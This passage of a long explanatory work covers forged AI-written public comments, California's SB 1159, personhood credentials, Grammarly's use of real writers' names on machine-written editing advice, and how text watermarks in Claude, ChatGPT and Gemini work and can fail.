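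Clicking a confirmation link proves only that someone controls the email account. A forger can give Clewis's name with a newly created address, and if the comment comes from the platform's own address, the confirmation request may go back to the platform. An agency can avoid this problem by finding contact details independently, for instance by mailing letters to a few hundred randomly chosen commenters at addresses listed in a public register. That wouldn't stop every forged comment, but it would show roughly how common forgery was before the board voted. Nastri told the South Coast board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check of the old comments and a secure portal for new ones.

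If the portal required a government identity document and a matching photograph, a campaign would struggle to submit thousands of letters in the names of people who had never heard of it. But residents would then have to attach a verified identity to an opinion that may become public. That could deter a tenant from criticising a landlord, or a refinery worker from supporting a rule that the employer opposes. California's open meetings law for local bodies lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. Requiring identification to stop a few forgers would end that protection for everyone.

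### California's new law

The legislature responded with Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to the governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the bill makes clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people and not AI bots.

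GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text of the act, which says that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" under California's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. The act also forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a real person contacted a government agency. The section containing this ban states no penalty. Residents may use AI for their own comments if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with how an ordinary person takes part.

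The act therefore permits helping a willing resident write a comment and forbids using AI to forge a resident's comment. It doesn't clearly forbid varying the text, because if 5,000 residents approve 5,000 differently worded letters, all of them really have contacted the agency.

The ban may also fail to cover the cases that inspired it. If Clevinger's denial is true and the South Coast emails involved no AI, the ban wouldn't cover them even if every one was forged. It also wouldn't cover a lobbyist who typed Clewis's letter by hand. The word "knowingly" could let a client who hires a platform and asks few questions claim not to have known about any fraud. In the net neutrality case, the broadband companies' contractors had fabricated people's consent, but the New York attorney general did not find that the companies themselves knew about it.

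An earlier California law on bots did not apply to these comments. It covers misleading people about a bot's identity to sell something or influence a vote in an election, and an air board's vote is not an election.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), that it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have", because no agency was treating AI systems as people. The committee's amendments added the ban on false representation and the protection for residents who use AI themselves.

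Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill. They argued that officials had no clear way to tell who had used AI and would have to question the public to find out. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that an agency could call an inconvenient person a machine and ignore their comment or records request. The protection for residents' own use of AI partly addresses this concern, but because it limits volume, officials must still decide how much participation is ordinary.

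The act lets agencies use the checking tools that California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to provide. According to the committee's description of the 2024 version of the AI Transparency Act, these tools cover images, audio and video, so they would not help with an email. Even a reliable text watermark would only suggest that a machine had produced the wording, and residents are allowed to have a machine write their comments.

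### Proving that one person is present

A personhood credential is meant to show that a real person is behind an account without revealing who. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed the term in *Personhood credentials* (2024). They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to connect the same person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

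These requirements seem to conflict, because to stop someone commenting twice, a site has to recognise them the second time. Cryptography can satisfy both. Here is one simplified way it could work for Maria Keller:

1. Keller's phone creates a long random number, the secret $k$, which never leaves the phone. From it, the phone calculates a public code that anyone can see but nobody can work backwards from to find $k$.
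2. Keller goes to an issuer, such as a county office, and proves that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. The issuer adds her public code to a list of valid codes.
3. When she comments on the heater rules, her phone calculates a pseudonym, $p=H(k,s)$. Here $s$ is the name of the consultation, and $H$ is a function that always gives the same result for the same input but is practically impossible to reverse.
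4. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that the secret behind this pseudonym belongs to one of the codes on the list. The proof does not reveal which code.
5. The agency checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym among those it has already received. If Keller tries to comment again, her phone can only produce the same pseudonym, and the agency rejects the second comment.

On another site, $s$ is different, so Keller's pseudonym is different too. Nobody without her secret can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same person. The issuer knows that Keller enrolled and may know her public code, but it can't calculate her pseudonyms from that.

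The proof in the fourth step is called a zero-knowledge proof. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend puts the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If you saw no difference either, you would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red. Similarly, Keller can convince the agency that she is on the list without pointing to her entry.

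The protection covers only what the credential reveals. If Keller signs both comments with her own name, or if both sites record the same internet address, the sites can link her comments without breaking any cryptography. A list of only twelve people wouldn't hide her very well either.

If an air board required a credential of this kind, someone with a single credential could submit only one comment instead of 20,000. But because the credential is anonymous, that person could still sign the comment "Anthony Clewis". The agency would have to check names separately or stop publishing them as though it had checked them. It would also need to know that the commenter lived in the district, which an issuer could ensure by enrolling only residents.

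### Exclusion, issuers and lending

People without identity papers, a suitable phone or an easy way to reach an issuer are the most likely to lack a credential. If the board accepted only comments with credentials, it would exclude some real residents in order to block fake comments. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers that check people in different ways, and they say services should keep alternatives to credentials. An air board could continue to accept spoken comments at meetings and letters on paper.

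However, each alternative weakens the limit. With five independent issuers, one person could hold five credentials, and a campaign would need 4,000 people to send 20,000 comments, which is still far better than having no limit. For public comments, including a few more residents seems worth a less precise count, because a board can tolerate that more easily than it can justify refusing to hear someone.

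Issuers would also gain power. An issuer could refuse to enrol a critic, cancel a credential, or add codes for people who don't exist. The system's privacy wouldn't help someone the issuer had turned away. Fake codes would be hard to catch because the proof hides which code someone used. Adler and colleagues want several issuers partly so that no single one can decide who counts as a person online. Auditors could also compare the length of a public list of codes with the number of people enrolled or living in the area. But if an issuer with a million codes secretly added 10,000, the list would grow by only 1%, which ordinary delays in removing people who had moved or died might explain.

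Lending is the hardest of these problems to prevent. Anyone who can prove they are a person can do so for someone else's benefit, out of loyalty or for money. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials should expire and that holders should periodically prove their presence again. The limit of one comment per person also makes lending less useful to a campaign, which can use each borrowed credential only once per consultation.

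The 2017 broadband campaign spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each, mostly without contacting the people it named. If residents charged $5 to lend a credential, 20,000 comments would cost $100,000, plus the cost of finding 20,000 people willing to take part and keep quiet. That would deter a student, but perhaps not an industry that expects to lose much more from the rule.

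A campaign could also pay residents to submit its comments under their own names. These residents would be able to confirm the comments by email and pass an identity check and a test for personhood, even if they had no opinion about water heaters.

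## Grammarly's advice in the names of real writers

From August 2025 to March 2026, the writing assistant Grammarly offered machine-written editing advice under the names of hundreds of authors, journalists and academics without asking them. Their position was similar to that of Anthony Clewis, who did not know that someone had written to an air board in his name. Grammarly's users, unlike the air board, knew they were dealing with software. They were unlikely to think that Stephen King had read their essay, but they might well have thought that he had agreed to take part or that the advice reflected his judgement.

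### What users saw

Grammarly, whose owner renamed itself Superhuman in October 2025, says that 40 million people use it each day. heise online's *After criticism* (2026) reports that the Expert Review feature worked on texts of at least 150 words. Anyone with a free account could try it, but after a few demonstrations only subscribers could see and insert its suggested wording.

The investigative journalist Julia Angwin, whose name the feature used, describes what users saw in her legal complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). The software first displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a line about her career. Comments such as "Lead with personal stake" and "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name beside particular passages. A user who clicked on one saw a longer suggestion and a note that it was "inspired"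 by her. The names also carried an icon like the checkmark on a verified account, according to *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga*, a summary of a Verge column on the course blog Writing, Rhetoric, and AI.

Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, found the disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page that had promised "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts". It said that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. The experts Grammarly named included the late astronomer Carl Sagan and two prominent critics of the technology industry, Shoshana Zuboff and Timnit Gebru.

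The feature attracted little attention for seven months. Barker (2025) received basic advice supposedly inspired by the philosopher John Dewey, who died in 1952, and described it in *Grammarly Revisited*, a review for Carleton College. Most of the living experts learned that Grammarly was using their names only after Wired and The Verge wrote about it in March 2026, if at all.

### Advice that almost any editor could give

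Newton, a technology journalist whose own name was on the list, tried the feature on a colleague's report of a protest. Its advice in the name of John Carreyrou, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, was to open with sensory detail such as "chalk dust in the air", because Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* uses vivid details. It also suggested a digression of doubtful value in the name of the journalist Kara Swisher. Newton knows Swisher and found this nothing like her blunt advice. The Verge's reporter also found the suggestions unlike the feedback The Verge's editors usually give, according to SFist's *SF-Based Grammarly's New AI Tools Use Experts' Identities Without Their Permission* (2026).

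Angwin also objected to the writing. In an essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, she says the software offered, as her suggestion, a question about whether Meta could be "quietly leveraging this intimate information". She thought the wording was clunky and oddly unspecific.

These are a few examples from people who were angry about the feature. Nobody gave Angwin or Swisher the same drafts and asked judges to pick out the real comments, as Schwitzgebel's team did with Dennett's answers. Some of the advice might have matched what the experts believe, since almost every editor believes that a weak opening needs sharpening. For the same reason, a comment like that is hardly any evidence of who made it. Newton could compare the imitation with Swisher herself, but a student who had never worked with her had only the name to go by.

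The name may have made bland advice more persuasive. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly was using scholars' authority to make its feedback "feel more credible" (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, 2026). One could test this by showing some users a comment with Angwin's name and others the same comment without it.

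### Whose judgement it was

Angwin alleges that Superhuman designed the feature so that customers would believe the experts were giving the comments, or were at least associated with them. The complaint contains no survey of what customers believed. A commenter at Language Log pointed out that "inspired by" conventionally means that the person did not authorise something. Another replied that Grammarly had gone further by attaching specific advice to specific people.

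The second commenter has the better argument. A user who understands "inspired by" may still think the software analysed Angwin's work to predict what she would say about their paragraph. If the software only produced a standard comment and attached a suitable name, that user has mistaken a machine's judgement for hers. A rule requiring companies to disclose machine-written text wouldn't correct this mistake, because the user already knows a machine wrote the comment.

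Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, said the feature produced suggestions inspired by published work, drawing on "publicly available information" through other companies' language models. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* recounts an interview in which The Verge's Nilay Patel repeatedly asked Mehrotra how much the company should pay to use Patel's name. Mehrotra answered that people whose work is used should get attribution.

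Attribution is a good defence of citing someone's work because readers can check the source. Anyone can open *Bad Blood* and see whether Carreyrou uses vivid details. But Carreyrou never read the draft about the protest, so readers have nothing to check the advice against, and putting his name on it credits him with a judgement he never made.

Newton concedes that an ordinary chatbot will also edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" if a user asks, without getting his permission or paying him. He still considers Expert Review worse, because Grammarly chose the people and sold the result. Chatbot users are also less likely to be misled, because they chose to type Newton's name themselves and have no reason to think he agreed to it.

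### Opting out, and withdrawal

Superhuman first responded by letting experts opt out by email. But experts had no easy way to find out whether they were included, because users could not choose a reviewer. Newton failed to get comments from the imitation of himself, and Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whom The Verge had found on the list, pasted in article after article without getting any from hers. Defector's *Vindicated At Last In My Years-Long Loathing Of Grammarly* points out that dead experts could not opt out at all.

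On 11 March 2026 the company disabled the feature. Mehrotra apologised, called the experts' complaints of misrepresentation valid, and told Times Higher Education that the feature had got very little use. Angwin sued the same day in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent. Mehrotra said the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin filed, and that her claims were "without merit". As of June 2026, Law360's case-tracking page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed the complaint but no answer from the company and no ruling.

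### The right to one's own name

Angwin's main claims concern the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's identity. Under California's common law, she must show that the company used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. A California statute also forbids knowingly using someone's name without consent "on or in products" or to sell them. New York's 1909 law requires a living person's written consent before anyone uses their name for advertising or trade. Her fourth claim is that the company unjustly enriched itself.

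*Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) explains that a copyright case depends on whether a company copied someone's creative work, while a publicity case depends on whether it used their identity. Grammarly could therefore have infringed Angwin's right of publicity without copying any of her sentences.

Angwin also doesn't have to prove that any user was fooled. Even if every customer had read the disclaimer, Superhuman would still have used her name in a product without asking. Better imitation wouldn't have helped the company, because it would have needed her consent even for advice she agreed with. Her publicity claims therefore look fairly strong, although the company may argue that it was only referring to published work.

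The damages are harder to predict. California's statute sets a minimum of $750 per person, or $375,000 for 500 writers, which is a small sum for a company that claims to earn $700 million a year. The statute also lets people recover profits from the use of their names. Angwin alleges that the company made millions from subscriptions that included Expert Review, but they also included many other tools, and few customers may have subscribed for the names.

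### Opinions that someone never expressed

Other legal claims are available to people whose names appear on words they never wrote. They differ in what the person has to prove:

| Claim | Commercial use? | Risk of misleading people? | Damage to reputation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity | Yes | No | No |
| False endorsement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defamation | No | Yes | Yes |
| False light | No | Yes | No, but must be highly offensive |

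The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, prohibits false endorsement, which means misleading people about whether someone sponsors or approves a product. The disclaimer, the checkmark and the wording on the screen would all matter to such a claim. Angwin did not make one, perhaps because of a recent case in the same court. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the judge let two voice actors pursue publicity claims over AI clones of their voices but dismissed their federal trademark claims. But the company had sold those voices under invented names, so a writer whose real name appeared on the screen might have done better.

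Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and an invented quotation can qualify. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that altering someone's words can be defamatory if it materially changes their meaning, and recognised that a made-up quotation may harm people by showing an attitude they don't hold. Public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Angwin worries that a user who gets a bad grade after following advice given in her name will blame her, but advice like "Sharpen the opening" is unlikely to disgrace her, and she did not sue for defamation.

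Suppose a free leaflet announces that Maria Keller now supports the bypass. The leaflet sells nothing, so the right of publicity doesn't fit. Defamation is doubtful too, because supporting a bypass is respectable, unless readers take the leaflet to mean that she broke a promise to voters. The closest fit is false light, a claim for publicly giving a false and highly offensive impression of someone. It has a precedent in England, where a court in 1816 stopped a publisher from selling poems falsely advertised as Lord Byron's. California recognises false light, but New York's courts do not. Someone who falsely attributes a respectable opinion to a New Yorker, without selling anything, may therefore face little legal risk under any of the four.

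### Parody, criticism and quotation

Keller's critics can quote and attack what she really said about the bypass without her permission. California's publicity statute exempts news, public affairs and political campaigns, and New York's courts make a similar exception for matters of public interest. Angwin's complaint cites *Finger v. Omni* (1990) for the general rule in New York, but the defendant in that case, a magazine, won. It had illustrated an article about fertility research with a photograph of a large family without asking them.

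Parody can go further and attribute invented words to a real person. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a fake interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The jury had found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact. A parodist therefore benefits when readers can tell that the imitation is fake, and a crude exaggeration may be safer than a faithful copy.

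California also protects works that add enough new expression to a person's likeness, a defence called transformative use. The defence doesn't always succeed early in a case. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* describes a 2023 ruling that let a former reality-show contestant pursue a claim against a face-swapping app. Grammarly would probably struggle to use the defence for Expert Review too, because the feature used the names for their authority and didn't comment on the people named.

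A company can still teach what famous writers taught. One Language Log commenter gave the example of a service that edits drafts to follow the rules in Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style*, which should need no permission if the company describes it carefully. Grammarly could have quoted a passage from *Bad Blood* and offered its own advice about sensory detail.

### When pretending to be someone is a crime

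Some laws against impersonation apply to text as well as to voices and images. California's Penal Code makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, without consent and in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. An impersonation is credible if someone would reasonably believe, or did believe, that the offender was that person. New York has a similar offence of impersonating someone electronically to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud.

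These laws fit the letter in Clewis's name much better than they fit Expert Review. Whoever sent that letter pretended to be Clewis, although a prosecutor would also have to prove the sender's purpose. Grammarly's users had no good reason to think Angwin was typing the comments.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, adopted a rule against posing as a business or government agency and proposed extending it to cover posing as an individual. Many newer laws respond to synthetic voices and images. *Is This Real?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a growing number of state laws on AI content that replicates a person's identity, likeness or voice. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would prohibit digital replicas made without consent, and the Authors Guild's *Authors Sue Grammarly* urges Congress to add explicit protection for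 authors' names. Writers need this protection more than actors do, because a written imitation may contain nothing recognisable except the name.

### A copy made with consent

Kaag, who criticised Grammarly, had made a chatbot for the company Rebind. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts and answers to questions about *Walden*, Henry David Thoreau's account of living in the woods. Rebind obtains such commentary under contract, and its software uses the expert's own words in a conversation with the reader. Kaag has an interest in making Grammarly look bad by comparison, but Rebind does differ in that a reader who asks about solitude gets something Kaag said about *Walden*, and he knew his words would be used this way.

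The software can still select an unsuitable passage, or use a remark about one chapter to answer a question about another, but anyone who doubts the answer can compare it with the recording. Dennett had also consented to being imitated, so that experiment was fair to him, but the answers were still the machine's. Kaag's chatbot mostly avoids this problem by repeating what he said, so it is much less useful to a reader whose question he never answered.

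## Watermarks in the text of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

An email to an air board or a comment on Reddit cannot be checked against a recording, as an answer from Kaag's chatbot can, but its wording may now contain evidence that a machine produced it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers cannot see but anyone with a secret key can test for. Dennett called for something similar in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking their models' text in the second half of 2026 because European law now requires it. Google had already been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years.

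### A key that settles the choice of words

In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and two likely next words are "overcast" and "grey". Normally, a random number determines which one the model writes. A watermark replaces that number with one that anyone with the key can recalculate later.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this in 2022. A formula combines the key with the preceding words and gives each candidate word a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding words always produce the same numbers. The model picks the candidate with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that candidate.

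Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and happens to get an $r$ of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.7:

$$0.5^{1/0.6}\approx 0.315\qquad\qquad 0.7^{1/0.4}\approx 0.410$$

The model writes "grey", although "overcast" was the likelier word. After a different sentence the numbers would be different, and "overcast" might win.

The exponent keeps unlikely words from winning too often. A word with a probability of 1% scores only 0.37 even if its $r$ is 0.99. In fact the exponent makes each word win exactly as often as it would have without the watermark. A candidate scores less than $x$ if its $r$ is less than $x^p$, which happens with probability $x^p$. To find how often "overcast" wins, multiply the density of its scoring $x$ by the chance that "grey" scores less, and add this up over all values of $x$:

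$$P(\text{overcast})=\int_0^1 0.6\,x^{-0.4}\times x^{0.4}\,dx=\int_0^1 0.6\,dx=0.6$$

The powers of $x$ cancel for any number of candidates because the probabilities add up to 1. *TextSeal2* (2026) uses the term "distortion-free" for schemes that preserve the model's probabilities when averaged over all possible keys. Some other schemes raise the probability of words on a "green list" that the key selects, which makes the text easier to detect but lowers its quality somewhat.

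### Adding up the evidence

The detector needs only the text and the key, which it uses to calculate the $r$ of each word. A person who doesn't know the key will use words with high and low $r$ equally often, so their average will be about 0.5. The average is higher in marked text because a high $r$ made a word more likely to be chosen. When the choice is between "overcast" and "grey" at the probabilities above, the chosen word's $r$ averages 0.66.

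The usual test, which Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse for a newer watermark, gives extra weight to numbers close to 1:

$$S=-\sum_{i}\ln(1-r_i)$$

An $r$ of 0.7 adds 1.2 to the total, and an $r$ of 0.99 adds 4.6. Each word in unmarked text adds 1 on average, while each choice in marked text like the one between "overcast" and "grey" adds 1.49 on average, so a hundred such choices would total about 149. A hundred unmarked words would total about 100 and would exceed 125 only 1% of the time, so a total near 149 would be strong evidence of a watermark. But ten marked choices would total only about 15, which ten unmarked words exceed by chance about 7% of the time.

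### Knockout rounds

Aaronson's scheme has a drawback. Because the key settles every choice, a model that receives the same prompt twice tends to give the same answer twice. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, leaves more to chance. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe it as a tournament:

1. The model draws several entrants according to its usual probabilities. The same word can enter more than once.
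2. The key and the preceding words give each entrant a number.
3. The entrants meet in pairs, and the one with the higher number advances. The winners meet again, with new numbers, until one word is left.

With one round and two entrants, both are "overcast" 36% of the time, both are "grey" 16% of the time, and there is one of each 48% of the time. If "grey" has the higher number, it wins all the mixed pairs, so its chance rises from 40% to 64%. If "overcast" has the higher number, the chance of "grey" falls to 16%. Each case is equally likely, so "grey" still appears 40% of the time on average. If "grey" also has the higher number in a second round, its chance rises to 87%. More rounds strengthen the pattern but make the choice of word less random.

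The detector calculates the same numbers for the words in a text and averages them. Claude's watermark is a version of this method. Nemecek and colleagues explain that SynthID-Text also has a setting that distorts the model's probabilities to strengthen the signal, and that outsiders cannot inspect the settings a company uses.

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, limits the key's influence in another way. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and helps decide which block the next word comes from. Within the block, the model chooses according to its usual probabilities. A fixed budget caps how much of the model's randomness the key can control. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that this cap can make textGrain's mark undetectable where Aaronson's remains detectable, in long texts whose words are highly predictable and many of whose words have been replaced by edits. OpenAI reports that textGrain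 matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Both can be true, since the proof concerns a limit that ordinary passages may not approach.

### Why short and factual passages carry little signal

If a sentence begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. In Aaronson's scheme, if one word has a probability of 98% and the other 2%, each marked choice adds an average of 1.08 to the score instead of 1.49, and about 35 times as many choices are needed for equally strong evidence.

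Computer code is similarly constrained. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection on code was close to guessing. OpenAI found much lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks pairs of neighbouring words together to try to get more evidence from predictable text, since a pair can offer a choice even where each word offers little.

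Short texts are a problem for any method. The new EU rules make an exception for "very short text", according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). A ticked box in a survey carries no pattern, and advice such as "Sharpen the opening" carries hardly any. If GPT-4 Turbo had watermarked its text, its *Question Time* answers of about 200 words would have been long enough to test, but a two-sentence quotation from one of them would not.

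### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a later regulation gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December. The mark is invisible, and other rules govern when publishers must label a text for readers.

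The act requires marking that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as this is technically feasible. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) concluded that no single method met all the requirements. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail and commits them to providing a means of detection. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, this can be a public specification, software or an online service, free to users.

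Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released code that lets other developers use the method. They can't use the code to test for Gemini's own watermark, because they don't have Google's key.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now carry the watermark, some as old as Claude Opus 3. The company marks their text worldwide, including text that customers obtain through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because it had no lasting way to limit marking to one region. Users cannot turn it off. Some complained that a watermark must make Claude's writing worse and cancelled their subscriptions, but the evidence on prose doesn't support them. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference. Nemecek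 and colleagues found that the mark affected prose no more than a change in the model's random numbers did, though it lowered the correctness of code from one of their two models by three percentage points.

OpenAI had been more hesitant, and in 2024 it held back a finished text watermark. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would begin marking text, though it described the technology as early and significantly limited. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the mark would reach eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex over the following weeks. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn it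 on.

| Company | Method | Marked text | Who can test for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Text from listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and some business customers |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, and other text if a developer turns marking on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
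| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini text | No public tool as of September 2026 |

If a Los Angeles resident asks Claude to write a letter to the air board, the letter will be watermarked, but a letter from ChatGPT probably won't be, because the resident is outside the EU. A company that generates comments through OpenAI's developer service would have to turn on watermarking itself, and would have good reason not to if it wanted the comments to look like residents' own work.

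Ordinary readers cannot test for any of these marks. The public checking tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) covers images and audio but not text. Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (2026), published on the day the transition ended, quoted Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to detect the marks.

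### Ten thousand comments

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises test results published by OpenAI. The company set the detector to flag about 1% of unwatermarked texts by mistake. At that setting, the detector identified about 80% of watermarked psychology passages that were 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) long and about 95% of those that were 400 tokens long. After a quarter of the words had changed, it detected 17%.

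Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments of about 200 tokens, and that all the machine-written ones came from OpenAI's models and were watermarked. If 1,000 are machine-written, the detector catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human comments. If only 100 are, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human comments.

| Machine-written comments | Caught | Human comments flagged | Flagged comments that are machine-written |
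|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, unedited | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100, unedited | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1,000, a quarter of the words changed | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 100, a quarter of the words changed | 17 | 99 | 15% |

Longer comments would hardly help when only 100 are machine-written. At 400 tokens, the detector would catch 95 of them but still flag 99 human-written comments.

A stricter threshold would help much more. *TextSeal2*, a paper by researchers who have released their own watermark, reports a test of textGrain on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 84% of 200-token answers to everyday questions. If it did as well on the comments, it would catch 84 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag about 10 human ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be right. The result may not carry over to ChatGPT, because the range of possible wordings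 varies with the model and the subject.

The 17% detection rate is a bigger problem for an agency, because many people edit a draft before they send it. *EntroBench* (2026), a set of tests for watermarks, also found that ordinary use, without any intent to deceive, could substantially weaken the signal. An agency therefore can't assume that people wrote the comments that the detector doesn't flag. In the third row of the table, 830 of the 1,000 machine-written comments would go undetected.

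On unedited text, these results are no better than those of the best detectors without a key in Epoch AI's test. But watermarks, unlike those detectors, don't depend on machines writing differently from people. A distortion-free watermark would work just as well if a model imitated Maria Keller perfectly, as long as the model still had as many choices between words. The detector checks how well the word choices match the key, and Keller's own letters would match it only by chance.

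### A proofread letter

A common objection to watermarks is that they can mark a person's own writing. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, argues that Claude also marks text it has only proofread, although the act exempts such help. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy or translate a press release could get an AI mark on it.

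Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Keller asks Claude to correct the punctuation in her letter, Claude writes the whole letter out again but keeps nearly all her words. The model gives each of those words a probability close to 1, so the key has almost no effect on which words appear. A handful of corrections will usually be too few for a detector to find the watermark.

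This is a good answer for proofreading, but not for heavier help. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a resident who writes to the air board in Spanish and has Claude translate the letter will send a marked letter, even though every opinion in it is the resident's own. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Puccetti notes that the act exempts assistive uses without defining them, so the law doesn't clearly settle which kinds of help are exempt either. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the detectors flag lightly edited human writing, and Nemecek and colleagues could not measure it because they had no access to a detector.

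### Models that leave no mark

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, and a change in the law won't add a watermark to copies people already have. The most successful programs in *IMPersona* used open models, as did three of the survey-taking agents that Rilla and colleagues tested. Puccetti suggests building watermarks into open models themselves, which might work for new releases.

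Companies that run an open model for customers can add a mark, but that creates a different problem. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same model, each with its own key. Someone who wanted to check a post would have to consult a hundred detectors. The false positives would add up too. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, independently of the others, at least one of them would flag 63% of human texts:

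$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

To bring that down to 1%, each detector would have to flag only about one human text in 10,000, and would then miss more short machine-written texts. Puccetti proposes a central service, run by a trusted authority, that would pass a text to every participating provider. That would save people from visiting a hundred websites, but the detectors would still need these stricter thresholds.

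Watermarks can still help, because many people who have a machine write in somebody else's name will use a popular chatbot. But anyone determined to avoid a watermark can choose a model without one, so watermarks will catch careless impersonators more often than careful ones.

### Accusations and access to the detector

Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI raised two concerns about fairness in 2024 when it explained why it was withholding its watermark. The first was that even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags when people test a lot of text. The second was that detection would affect non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI to help them write.

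A watermark avoids the early detectors' bias against simple English, because simple wording doesn't make a student's own writing more likely to match the key. But if a student writes an essay and has Claude improve the English, the essay may carry a genuine watermark, and a teacher may treat it as proof that Claude came up with the ideas. A native speaker with the same ideas is less likely to need that help. The headline of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the mark to a badge of shame.

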